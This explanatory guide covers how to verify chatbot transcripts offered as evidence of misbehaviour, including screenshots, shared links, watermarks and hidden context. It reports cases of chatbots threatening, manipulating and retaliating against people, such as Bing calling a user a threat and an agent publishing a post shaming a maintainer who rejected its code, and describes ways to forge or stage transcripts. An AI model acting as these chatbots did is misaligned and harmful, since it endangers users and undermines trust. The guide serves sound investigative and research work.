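# Verifying chatbot transcripts offered as evidence of misbehaviour

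## What a chatbot transcript records and what it leaves out

A chatbot transcript is a record presented as showing what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other. It may be a screenshot, a shared link (a web page, hosted by the chatbot's company, that shows all or part of a conversation), an export (a file of conversations that a user downloads from the company) or a server record (the company's own copy). Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have offered such records as proof that a chatbot lied to someone, threatened them or flattered them into a delusion.

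Outsiders find chatbot transcripts hard to verify. The person offering a transcript chose what to show, the company that could confirm it may not want to, and the chatbot may well reply differently the next time. A transcript also shows only some of what produced a reply, and what it leaves out can change how the rest should be interpreted.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. It normally picks at random, weighted by probability, so a token with a probability of 70% is chosen about seven times in ten. Two people who send identical messages can therefore get different replies, as can one person who sends the same message twice.

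Operators can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the same text can still produce different replies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The replies differed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Once the researchers made the order independent of the server's load, all 1,000 replies were identical.

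Users of a public chatbot usually can't control any of this, so a journalist who retypes a user's question and gets a harmless answer has learned little about whether the user got a harmful one.

### What else the model received

The context is the text that goes into the model. It includes the conversation so far and usually a good deal of text that never appears on the screen.

Most chats begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or developer that runs the chatbot. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that every conversation in the apps for Claude, the company's chatbot, starts with one. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so a reader with a transcript in which Claude searched the web cannot look up the instructions that applied. Developers who build products on Claude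 write their own system prompts and can add instructions partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes system messages that take precedence over the user's, including some that reach the model for only a single turn (one message in the conversation), so a reply can depend on an instruction that applied only to that turn.

Users also add hidden text, often without thinking of it as part of the chat. ChatGPT's custom instructions are standing requests that OpenAI applies to all of a user's conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they can run to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on the larger paid plans, enough for a detailed character sketch. People who open a shared link do not see them, though the export includes them. Saved memories have a similar effect and are harder to reconstruct later.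 According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude has since July 2026 drawn on memory entries that it also updates during conversations, so someone who checks the entries three months after a chat may not find the ones that shaped it.

A chatbot may also draw on files and the results of tools, such as web searches or calendar lookups. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company added audio files and iCloud mail and calendars to these sources in October 2026 alone. Text returned by a tool may contain instructions planted by an outsider, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic trains models to resist it.

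A chatbot's product name does not identify the model that replied. In October 2026 OpenAI began serving GPT-6 Sol to most paying subscribers in ordinary chats and GPT-6 Luna to users of its free and Go plans, all under the name ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns developers that in software built on Claude, an automatic router or a fallback after a refusal can switch models in the middle of a conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and could not estimate which model had written the replies for nine of the 19.

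A case from early 2026 shows how much can hang on the hidden part. It is the highest-scoring incident in the collection that Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, assembled from posts on the social network X, where they looked for AI systems that covertly worked against their users' intentions. An AI agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The post alone could not show whether the agent's owner had asked for that sort of behaviour. The owner later released the system prompt, which did not explicitly call for it, and that made the incident more worrying. (The owner, of course, had a reason to prefer that finding.)

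### Branches

Many chat interfaces let a user edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply, which splits the conversation into a tree of branches. If a user asks for a second version of every reply in a six-turn chat (three messages and three replies), and carries on from both versions each time, the tree has eight different endings. A screenshot shows only one of them. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for cryptographically signed transcripts, argues that this branching makes the idea of a "true" history ambiguous.

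A user can also mislead people without changing a word of the transcript, by requesting many replies and showing only one. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain message with a threat once in 50 tries on average. Someone who asks for 20 replies has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one threat (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33) and can present it as the chatbot's answer. The same odds can make an honest accuser look wrong, because an investigator who sends the message 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no threat.

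Branches can also spread over several chats. In September 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's web users a command for branching a conversation. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) explains that the command copies the history up to a chosen message into a new conversation and leaves the original intact. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match*, the copy has a title that begins with "Branch" and a horizontal line where the branch starts, but cropping a screenshot can remove both.

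An accuser who doesn't produce the other branches of a conversation isn't necessarily hiding them, because even the account holder may be unable to see them. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, users complained that they had lost the arrows for moving between versions of a message, and one could no longer open a reply that had taken 38 minutes to generate. In another thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, users found that they could no longer edit a message once they had sent the next one.

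### Four questions

Arguments over a transcript tend to run four questions together:

1. Did this product produce these words?
2. Has anyone altered them?
3. Is the record complete, meaning that it includes everything that shaped the reply?
4. Does the behaviour count as misbehaviour?

A transcript is authentic if the chatbot it is attributed to produced the words and nobody has altered them. A reply copied faithfully from a hobbyist's model and labelled "ChatGPT" is unaltered but is still false evidence against ChatGPT. To rule that out, an investigator has to establish the record's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. An authentic transcript can still be badly incomplete, and even a complete one may not show the chatbot doing anything wrong.

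Verification can help show whether a transcript is authentic and complete. Whether it shows misbehaviour is a matter of judgement, and careful people disagree about the same text. When several members of Moore and colleagues' team labelled messages independently, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.45 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Signatures and server logs would not have resolved these disagreements. Xing and colleagues similarly say that their own system would confirm that an exchange took place, but not whether the answer was any good.

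Even careful work can lose information by mixing these questions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report can mislead: a doctored screenshot, a false account of the behaviour or its context, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, and an experiment that looks like real use. Yet the model that sorted their posts gave each one a single scheming score out of nine. Under their rubric, a post could score five because its evidence was partial, the behaviour it described was minor, or its credibility was in doubt, and the score alone doesn't show which reason applied.

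### A villain in six turns

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to play a blackmailer in a crime story and to stay in the part. The chatbot agrees. The user writes that they have found the second set of accounts, and the chatbot asks who else knows. The user replies that nobody else knows yet, but that they will call the police in the morning. In the sixth turn, the chatbot writes, "Then think about who collects your daughter from school." A reader of the chat cannot see that the user's custom instructions tell the chatbot never to add disclaimers, or that the threat is the second version of the sixth turn. In the first version, the chatbot stepped out of the part and asked whether the user wanted to continue.

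Suppose the user posts a screenshot cropped to the last two turns. A reader sees a person mention the police and a chatbot threaten a child, but cannot see the story. The screenshot also doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote those words, since a user can change the text of a web page before capturing it. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which deals with reports of abuse on social media, mentions that moderators sometimes guard against this by asking people to refresh the page during a screen recording.

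A shared link to the whole chat would show the opening request, and most readers would lose interest at that point. It would not show the custom instructions or, if it covers only the branch on display, the milder first version. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat shared links as records that nobody can doctor, while Xing and colleagues object that the company can change what the link displays. These views are partly compatible, because a user cannot alter the company's page as they could a screenshot (unless the product lets users rewrite the chatbot's replies), but the company can. Even an unaltered link can mislead. If the user had put the request to play a blackmailer in the custom instructions, the link would show an apparently ordinary conversation that ends in a threat.

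The export would contain those instructions and perhaps the discarded reply. But it is a file on the accuser's own computer, and the accuser could edit it. The server record could hold the most, including both versions of the sixth turn, the time of each, the model and the system prompt. Its actual contents depend on what the company logs and how long it keeps the logs. Outsiders can see the record only if the company or a court lets them, and the company may itself be the accused.

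Researchers can also crop a conversation unintentionally. Moore and colleagues labelled messages with a model that received each message along with the three before it. In the villain chat, that window covers the third to sixth turns and leaves out the request to play a part. The team needed many rounds of revision to get the labelling model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. A request for fiction does not always excuse what follows, however. One participant in their study began by generating stories with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

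### Who relies on transcripts, and what mistakes cost

Journalists and researchers often work from the same logs. Some participants in the study by Moore and colleagues had also given their logs to the press, and journalists referred some of them to the team after looking into the events the logs described. That reporting was a real check on the logs, but because the logs are shared, a news story and an academic paper about the same user may not be independent evidence. Transcripts are now also used to build tests for newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 test histories from the conversations of 18 users. A passage that someone had altered, or that lacked its earlier turns, would affect the result of every model tested.

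Courts and companies act on transcripts as well. Xing and colleagues point to three court cases. In the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, plaintiffs blamed chatbot replies for the harm they alleged. The coding company Replit updated its AI agent after an incident that people first reported on X, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

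If people believe a false accusation, a company may be held responsible for text its chatbot never produced, or engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist. In a criminal case, the user may be harmed instead. For example, if the transcript is missing the first turn, where the user said they were writing a novel, a question asked for the novel could look like part of a plan to commit a crime.

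Dismissing a true report does damage that is harder to see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their sorting model to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to assume a mundane error when in doubt. Of 183,420 posts that passed a first filter, 895 scored high enough to count. That caution is reasonable for a count that sceptics will examine, but an unknown number of the other 182,525 posts were presumably accurate. Moore and colleagues left out logs that were difficult to parse, including image files, so their study could have excluded truthful people who had kept only screenshots. In the logs they did keep, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about one in ten of the messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Anyone who assumed that no commercial chatbot would write such a thing would have rejected those transcripts as fakes.

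## Screenshots as the only record, 2022 to early 2023

For roughly its first six months, ChatGPT had no button for sharing a conversation, so people took screenshots. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sharing Threads*, a user quoted ChatGPT's advice to copy the text into a document or capture the screen. A user in another thread, *Suggesting a feature*, complained that images were inconvenient for a whole conversation. Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, addressed this with a browser extension that captured a full conversation and gave it a web address, according to TechCrunch's *ShareGPT lets you easily share your ChatGPT conversations*. But the extension ran on the user's computer, so it presumably copied whatever the page displayed, including any words the user had changed.

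### The Bing screenshots

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list use a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and had the internal code name Sydney. Within days users were posting images of replies that scolded or threatened them. The software developer Simon Willison gathered the best known in a blog post on 15 February, *Bing* (2023). Nine days later, in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), he said the post had drawn over a million unique visitors.

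One set of images came from the Reddit user Curious_Evolver, who had asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing gave the date as 12 February 2023, then changed the year to 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It ended by demanding an apology, and a button under the message let the user admit being wrong. In another set, Bing wrote that losing its memory of past conversations made it "sad and scared". A third came from Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published what appeared to be Bing's system prompt. When he asked for its opinion of him, Bing called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him.

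Willison admitted that the Avatar exchange looked like a prank, but he believed it because it resembled other reports, Curious_Evolver's comment history looked like an ordinary person's, and Ben Thompson, a technology writer he trusted, had described similar behaviour. None of these reasons came from examining the image. The resemblance was weaker evidence than it seemed, since anyone forging a Bing screenshot in the second week could copy the style of screenshots from the first week.

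The post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk among other topics, also relied partly on style. Its author couldn't be certain that every example was real, but thought the shared failures and repetitive phrasing would be hard for a human to fake. That might have been true of a person typing unaided, but ChatGPT was already available and could write repetitive pleading on request.

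In *Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, one member doubted the reports. The member had tried and failed to provoke similar replies from Bing, as had at least two friends, and argued that somebody would have posted a video by then if the reports were true. Another member replied that a person willing to fake several screenshots might also fake a video, and that these models answer the same question differently each time.

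Repeating the questions had a further problem, because Bing searched the web while replying. A commenter on the LessWrong post warned that Bing was now retrieving people's comments about Sydney and adding them to its context. A tester who got a strange reply from about 16 February onwards might therefore have been seeing an imitation of replies that had already been published.

Asking Bing whether a transcript was real didn't help either, because it had no record of other people's chats to check. When a user gave it a link to Willison's article, it replied that he had made the conversation up.

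The system prompt had better support than most of the screenshots. Willison thought Bing could have invented the text von Hagen obtained, but other people had extracted effectively the same text by different methods, and invented text would probably have differed each time. Bing could in principle have found the first leak online and repeated it, although von Hagen, at least, had told it not to search the web.

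### The conversations that reporters published

The screenshots also led journalists to try Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen them going around before he started his own two-hour conversation. The Times published the transcript, which was about 10,000 words long, on 16 February. Roose (2023) wrote in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the transcript was complete except for a few annotations with links to other websites.

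The most famous line in Roose's transcript with Bing is "I want to be alive". Roose got it by introducing Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asking Bing to describe its own and to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing began its reply by calling this an experiment and not its real self. A screenshot cropped to the middle of that message would have left out both the request and the disclaimer.

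Bing later declared that it loved Roose and that he did not love his wife. Roose wrote that the declaration came out of nowhere, and readers could check the preceding turns to decide whether they agreed. In March, *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) used the published log to offer another explanation of the chatbot's behaviour, which would not have been possible with a screenshot of the declaration alone.

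Readers still had to trust the Times, because the transcript was text that the newspaper had typeset itself. But Roose had discussed the conversation with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who treated it as real and called it "part of the learning process". Scott suggested that the length of the conversation might have contributed to the odd replies.

O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that Bing compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. At one point it produced a toxic answer and erased it within seconds. In Roose's conversation, a safety filter apparently deleted a message about making a deadly virus and replaced it with a generic error. A screenshot taken before the deletion would have preserved text missing from a later copy of the page.

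### What Microsoft confirmed

Fortune showed some of the replies to a Microsoft spokesperson, who said the company expected mistakes during the preview and wanted feedback (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). The answer neither confirmed nor disputed the replies, and Pringle kept the word "allegedly".

Microsoft went further the next day in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It admitted that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke Bing into replies that did not fit its intended tone. The post suggested that long sessions confused the model and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. This confirmed that Bing could behave this way, but not that any particular screenshot was real. Reports of such replies in shorter sessions could also be true, since O'Brien got defensive replies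 after only a handful of questions.

One member of the Mac forum argued that Microsoft would surely have denied any hoax that went viral. I'd expect most companies to do that, but Microsoft had less reason to. TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft’s Business* reported that the Bing app had almost overtaken Google's in downloads, and quoted an employee who considered any writing about Bing a win.

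Microsoft's actions are stronger evidence than its silence that the screenshots were genuine. Willison noted that by 17 February it had limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day, and that Bing was refusing to discuss itself. Microsoft is unlikely to have restricted a new product that much because of forged screenshots. The limits also prevented outsiders from repeating the long conversations in which much of the behaviour had appeared.

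Some evidence predated the launch. Digital Trends described a complaint that a user had posted on Microsoft's support site on 23 November 2022 about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Its author could not have been copying screenshots from February. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, also reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing more than a year earlier.

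This evidence makes it very likely that Bing produced replies like those in the famous screenshots, and most of those screenshots are probably authentic, but any particular one could still be forged.

### How to fake a screenshot of a chat

In an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist who investigates disinformation, described three ways to fake a screenshot of a tweet. A forger can use a photo editor, use a website that generates fake tweets, or edit the HTML (the code that tells a browser what to display) of a real tweet. The same methods work for screenshots of chats.

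Editing the page's HTML is the hardest kind of forgery to detect. When someone opens a conversation, the company's server sends the text to their browser, which keeps a working copy and draws the page from it. Using the developer tools built into desktop browsers, a user can replace a sentence of the chatbot's reply in this copy, and the browser redraws the page with the correct font, spacing and line breaks. The server's record stays the same, and reloading the page restores the original words, but a screenshot taken before reloading is an unedited image of a page with false text.

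Photo editing takes slightly more work. MakeUseOf published a real ChatGPT exchange beside a fake one and estimated that a forger would need five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. The article also pointed out that forgers have a motive unrelated to AI, since shocking screenshots attract clicks. The comparison shows that a convincing fake is easy to make, but not how many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake.

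An investigator can usually check a screenshot of a tweet by looking for the original. Sardarizadeh made a fake BBC tweet about President Biden resigning, dated 7 September, then searched the BBC account and found no tweets containing the word "Biden" between 24 August and 21 September. He recommended web archives for finding deleted tweets. A private chat in early 2023 had no public original or archived copy. MakeUseOf advised readers to run the query themselves, while accepting that the answer might differ. People relied heavily on that test in 2024, when faked screenshots of Google's AI Overviews spread.

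Cropping can hide part of a conversation without any forgery, and the remaining pixels do not show what was above them. Even an uncropped screenshot usually shows only part of a long conversation, because the rest does not fit on the screen. At 300 words a screen, Roose's transcript would fill more than 30 images, and a reader given four of them could not tell how he had chosen them.

### What examining the image can show

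Careless forgeries have visible faults. MakeUseOf recommended looking for mismatched fonts and misplaced parts of the interface, though it warned that no method is guaranteed. These checks work best against photo editing. They find nothing when someone has edited the page's text in the browser before taking the screenshot. They can also cast suspicion on genuine screenshots, which may look unusual because of a browser extension, a different language or an interface the company was testing on a few users.

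An image file may also contain metadata, such as when the image was captured and which software saved it. Social media sites often remove this metadata on upload, so an investigator should ask for the original file. Even accurate metadata may not help. If someone alters a web page and then takes a screenshot, the metadata will correctly record the time of the screenshot but won't reveal that the page was altered.

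Forensic software designed for photographs can detect little in a screenshot of a chat. It looks for traces that cameras leave, such as faint sensor noise, and for differences in compression between parts of a picture. A face pasted in from another photograph often disturbs these patterns. A screenshot has no sensor noise, and most of a chat window is a single flat colour. A forger can copy letters from elsewhere in the same image, and they may match the surrounding text exactly. The software can also flag genuine text because its edges are sharper than those in photographs. If the forger then takes a screenshot of the doctored picture, every part of the new file has the same compression history.

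### OpenAI Verify and the 2026 watermarks

By 2026 a forger could also use an image generator to make a picture of a conversation that never took place. In May that year, OpenAI released OpenAI Verify, a public tool that can catch some of these fakes. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the tool checks an uploaded image for Content Credentials and SynthID. Content Credentials are digitally signed metadata about where a file came from and how it was made, in a format set by an industry group called C2PA. SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image's pixels, developed by Google DeepMind. Taking a screenshot of an image removes the credentials, but the watermark may survive.

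If someone asks ChatGPT to draw a screenshot of a chatbot making a threat and uploads it to Verify, the tool will probably find a signal. If someone instead changes the text of a real chat page and captures it, the screenshot has no signal, because no AI made the image. An honest screenshot has none either, so "no signal found" cannot distinguish the two. It also doesn't rule out AI generation, since heavy compression can destroy the watermark and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* pointed out, OpenAI's measures cover only its own products. OpenAI's lesson for journalists, *Spot The Fake* (2026), likewise warns that finding no signal does not prove an image real.

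A positive result also doesn't prove that a screenshot was faked. According to OpenAI's help page, these signals show that one of its tools processed an image, but not how much the tool changed. If someone asks ChatGPT to blur a name in a genuine screenshot, the new image could be flagged even though every word of the conversation is authentic.

Since October 2026 OpenAI has also watermarked the text that ChatGPT writes for users in the EU. This seems closer to what is needed, because an investigator could copy the words out of a screenshot and test them. The method, called textGrain, creates several adjusted versions of the model's next-token probabilities, which average out to the originals, and uses a secret key to choose one version at each step. A detector with the same key then checks whether a passage follows the resulting pattern more often than chance would predict.

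OpenAI tested the detector at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked text. Among the 24 official EU languages, it caught the most watermarked samples in Spanish (69.0%) and the fewest in Romanian (42.2%). OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the weaker languages. At the original Romanian rate, the detector would miss about 58% of watermarked passages and correctly pass 99% of unwatermarked ones. A negative result would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely for text without the watermark as for text with it, which is very weak evidence of forgery.

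Short passages are even harder to check. The EU's code of practice does not require watermarks in outputs under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and the blackmailer's threat in the crime-story example was nine words. Journalists can't run the test in any case, because OpenAI currently gives access to the detector only to research, academic and similar institutions that study the technology.

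Even with a perfect detector, the watermark would be a poor guarantee that a transcript is authentic. OpenAI designed it to survive light edits, so a forger could delete the word "not" from a long reply and the passage would probably still test as watermarked. A forger could also have ChatGPT write a threatening speech for a story, then paste it into a different conversation, and the false transcript would contain a genuine watermark.

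### The request for a share button

In the spring of 2023, a LessWrong user called Taleuntum was tired of having to guess which ChatGPT conversations were fake. *Feature Request to OpenAI* (Taleuntum, 2023) asked the company for a share button that would prove a conversation authentic. The post mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and was written before OpenAI introduced shared links in May.

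Taleuntum worried that some people were making ChatGPT look less capable than it was, while others were exaggerating its abilities and spreading panic. Some users of the free version also honestly mistook its answers for GPT-4's. Taleuntum had seen what looked like an obviously doctored screenshot in a presentation about ChatGPT's capabilities, but had not saved examples and struggled to find them again. The request is therefore good evidence that the problem bothered people, but a poor guide to how common it was.

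A proposed button would copy the whole conversation to the user's clipboard with a digital signature. OpenAI's server would compute a hash of the text and encrypt it with a secret key. Anyone could use the matching public key to check that nobody had changed a word or removed a turn. Naming the model inside the signed text, or giving each model its own key, would show which version had replied. Later designs for signed downloads build on this idea.

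Taleuntum anticipated two problems with signing copied chats. The first was that a user could type a message containing a fake reply, formatted so that the copied text seemed to include words from ChatGPT. Taleuntum suggested putting a special character around everything the user wrote and having the button mark any other occurrence of that character as ordinary text, so that nobody could mistake it for a boundary. The second problem was privacy. Copying a chat by hand at the time also copied the user's email address, and deleting the address from a signed text would invalidate the signature, so Taleuntum wanted OpenAI to leave it out from the start.

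The signature would have covered the displayed conversation, so readers could have detected cropping. As described, it would not have covered a hidden system prompt or replies that the user had generated and discarded.

A commenter proposed that ChatGPT display each message on a background of coloured shapes that encoded the conversation, so that every screenshot would contain evidence that it was genuine. Taleuntum liked that users would not have to do anything, but worried that the pattern would be ugly, that OpenAI would have to build a checking tool, and that websites would compress the images until the code was unreadable.

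The commenter calculated that a screen of 1,200 by 1,080 pixels showing six messages leaves about 210,000 pixels per message. The model's input could be 2,048 tokens long, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so the pattern would have to hold roughly 32,000 bits. With 16 colours, each patch stores four bits, so the pattern would need 8,000 patches of about 26 pixels each, or roughly five by five. Each patch would be smaller than the eight-by-eight-pixel blocks that JPEG compression works on, and the commenter conceded that the original bits would be hard to recover.

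Encoding only a hash would take far less room. A 256-bit hash needs 64 patches, each about 57 pixels square. But nobody can turn a hash back into text, so a checker would need the exact input, including any turns outside the screenshot, to recompute the hash and compare it. The commenter saw that this would make it hard to prove the prompt matched the picture. A forger can also compute a valid hash for a false conversation, so the pattern would still have needed OpenAI's signature.

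Taleuntum had also considered a link to a copy hosted by OpenAI, but disliked that the user could delete the conversation and remove the evidence for everyone. When OpenAI introduced shared links, Taleuntum welcomed them anyway and declared the request closed, writing that people could now prove ChatGPT's output was authentic.

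## Shared conversation links, from May 2023

OpenAI added shared links to ChatGPT in May 2023, and Claude, Gemini and Grok now have them too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presented them as a replacement for the "old and burdensome" practice of sharing screenshots. Anyone who opens a shared link gets the text of the conversation from the chatbot's company instead of the accuser's computer.

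### How a shared link works

When a user selects Share in ChatGPT on a computer, the website displays a preview of the conversation. If the user goes ahead, OpenAI creates a snapshot (a copy of the conversation at that moment) with its own web address, which the user can then post or send. When a reader opens the address, the text comes from OpenAI's server.

Edits that the user made in their own browser would not appear on the shared page, so a reader can infer that the company's system holds a conversation with these words in it. The reader has to open the link, because a screenshot of a shared page is as easy to fake as any other.

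Shared pages also carry details that a screenshot usually lacks. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 shared conversations from five chatbots. The researchers could extract the time of almost every turn from ChatGPT and Grok pages, and the model version from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages, but they could get neither from Claude pages. An investigator can compare the times with the accuser's story. A long gap between turns is not a sign that something is missing, since ChatGPT users in the study took about 26 minutes on average to reply, even with the most extreme gaps excluded.

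ChatGPT's links are anonymous by default, so a link doesn't show that the person offering it had the conversation. An investigator can test whether they did by saving the page, then asking the person to add a message with an agreed word and update the link. The word has to appear at the original address, because anyone can continue a copy of a shared ChatGPT conversation in their own account and share that copy.

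### Checking the address

A forger can copy the design of a shared page onto another website, so the reader needs to check the page's web address. According to Yan and colleagues, genuine links begin with chatgpt.com, claude.ai, grok.com or gemini.google.com, followed by "/share/" and an identifier. Google also uses short links beginning with g.co.

After the page has loaded, the browser's address bar shows its actual address, which can differ from the text of the link. The domain runs from the double slash to the next single slash, and its ending shows who controls it. For example, "chatgpt.com.saved-chats.example" would belong to the owner of saved-chats.example. A forger might also replace the "l" in "claude" with the digit 1. Typing the company's domain by hand and pasting in only the part of the link after the domain avoids both tricks.

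### What the page includes

The table compares the four chatbots' rules for personal accounts, except where it mentions work accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, a help page from Google and a consumer FAQ from xAI (2025), the company that makes Grok. "Unclear" means the answer isn't clear from the company's help pages on sharing. Google's page dates from when the company sold a plan called Gemini Advanced, and xAI's from May 2025, so some of their rules may have changed.

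| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the chat | All of it up to that point, or a single reply | All of it up to that point | All of it, or one prompt and its reply | A conversation; other options unclear |
| Changes at the same address | Owner can update the page | Owner can replace the snapshot | None after creation | Unclear |
| Files and tool data | Images and uploaded files can appear | No attached files or raw tool data | Uploaded images appear; the rest is unclear | Unclear |
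| Custom instructions | Absent | Unclear | Unclear, except for Gems | Unclear |
| Memories | List of memory sources absent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Custom persona | Unclear | Unclear | Name of the Gem appears; its instructions are optional | Unclear |
| Other branches | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Work accounts | Links open only inside the workspace | No public links | Google tells some users to export replies instead | Outside the scope of the FAQ |
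| How a link ends | Owner deletes the link, chat or account | Owner stops sharing or deletes the chat | After six months by default, or sooner if part of the chat disappears | Owner removes the link |

Owners can update some links, so two people who open the same address on different days may read different conversations. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains that updating a shared Claude chat replaces the old snapshot for everyone who has access. The owner may also have written the heading of a ChatGPT page, since OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* gives instructions for changing the title.

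The omissions from Claude's shared pages matter most in chats that involve files or tools. Suppose a user uploads a report, asks for a summary and gets an insult. The report might contain a planted instruction to insult the reader, but the shared page would show only the request and the reply. The same could happen with text that Claude retrieved through a connected tool. An investigator would have to ask the user for the file or the tool's output.

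OpenAI leaves custom instructions off shared pages, and ChatGPT's memory is only slightly easier to check. When ChatGPT personalises a reply, the account holder may see a Sources list below it showing the past chats, saved memories, instructions or files that contributed. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, shared links omit this list, which may be incomplete anyway. It would still be worth asking the accuser for a screen recording in which they open the list.

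Custom personas are harder to check. Google's are called Gems, and a shared chat created with one carries the Gem's name, so a reader knows to ask for its instructions. OpenAI's equivalent is a custom GPT. Identifying the GPT may not help much, because according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, people who open one through a public link can chat with it but not view its settings. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, beginning with Enterprise workspaces on 11 December 2026, and investigators may then be unable to try the persona at all. xAI tells users that they can choose personas for Grok or instruct it to be "unhinged", and that it may then be offensive. A reader who sees only an offensive reply should therefore ask which persona or instructions the user had chosen.

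None of the four companies says whether a shared page includes other branches. It almost certainly shows just one, because Yan and colleagues recorded every page as a single sequence of turns and list no alternative replies among the features they extracted. In August 2026, some ChatGPT users could no longer see their other branches. A reply to Andy's post on OpenAI's forum, *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, suggested looking for them in the export.

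Employees who want to report a chatbot's behaviour at work may have no public link to offer. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, a user can invite an outsider by email only if an administrator allows it, and the link opens only for the invited address. A journalist could therefore check the chat without readers being able to do the same. OpenAI's pages conflict on whether workspace links can include messages added after sharing. According to its general page, they can, while *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* states that later messages stay out until the user creates or updates a link.

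A dead link is not evidence of a hoax, because the owner may have closed their account or removed the page for privacy. Gemini's links also expire by default, so a link posted in November could stop working in May while articles that cite it stay online.

### The "first week at high school" message

In September 2024 the Reddit user SentuBill posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to start a conversation by asking, "How was your first week at high school?" SentuBill asked whether it had messaged first, and ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I did!" Some people suspected a fake, while others thought OpenAI was testing a chatbot that contacted users.

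SentuBill also posted a shared link, and the linked page also showed the conversation beginning with ChatGPT's question. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* that some publications claimed to have confirmed the exchange by reading the log on OpenAI's site. Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore* likewise treated the link as showing that ChatGPT had sent the first message.

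An AI developer, Benjamin de Kraker, then showed in a video how to stage a very similar page. He used custom instructions to make ChatGPT ask a particular question as soon as it received a message. He then sent a message, waited for the question and deleted his message. Lifehacker's *Was ChatGPT Really Starting Conversations With Users?* explained that this moved ChatGPT's question to the top of the chat, so anyone who opened a shared link would think that ChatGPT had written first. ChatGPT had written the question, but the page misled people because it omitted the custom instructions and the deleted message.

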